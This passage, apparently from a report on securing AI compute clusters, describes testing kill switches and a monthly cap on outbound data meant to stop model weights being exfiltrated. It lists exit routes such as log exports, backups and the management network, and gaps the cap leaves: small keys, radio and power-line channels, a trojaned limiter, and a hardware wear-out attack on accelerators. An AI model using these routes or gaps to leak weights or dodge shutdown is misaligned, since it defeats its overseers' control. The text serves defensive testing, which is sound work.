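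A pass shows that the remaining chips have everything they need to continue. However, a real kill switch might leave chips half-working, with their connections open and sending nonsense, so a second trial should make the accelerators hang instead of turning them off. Neither trial shows what would happen if two suppliers that share a foundry stopped together. After each trial, engineers should check whether speeds or settings have changed. Wan and colleagues describe a diagnostic procedure at ByteDance that accidentally removed a frequency lock and slowed the GPUs it had tested.

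To test the cap on outbound data, a team with full administrator rights tries to send 100 GB out of the cluster through every known exit, including log exports, backups and the management network. The team sends random data instead of real weights so that no weights leak if the cap fails. If the cap allows 50 GB a month, spread evenly, no more than about 1.7 GB should get out on any day, however many accounts and machines the team uses. The SL5 Standard calls for regular exfiltration tests but lets each operator decide how often to run them.

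Passing the test shows that the cap holds on those routes even when all the software behind it is hostile. A 32-byte key could still leak, because it would fit under any practical cap. The test doesn't cover hidden radio and power-line channels, and it can't show that the limiter itself is free of a trojan that lifts the cap on command.

The operator should keep sampling results throughout the cluster's life, because a chip that passes these tests once may still fail later. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks makes an accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early. The attack is intended to let the chip pass the vendor's tests when new and return errors later, so the accelerators that have run the longest should get extra checks.
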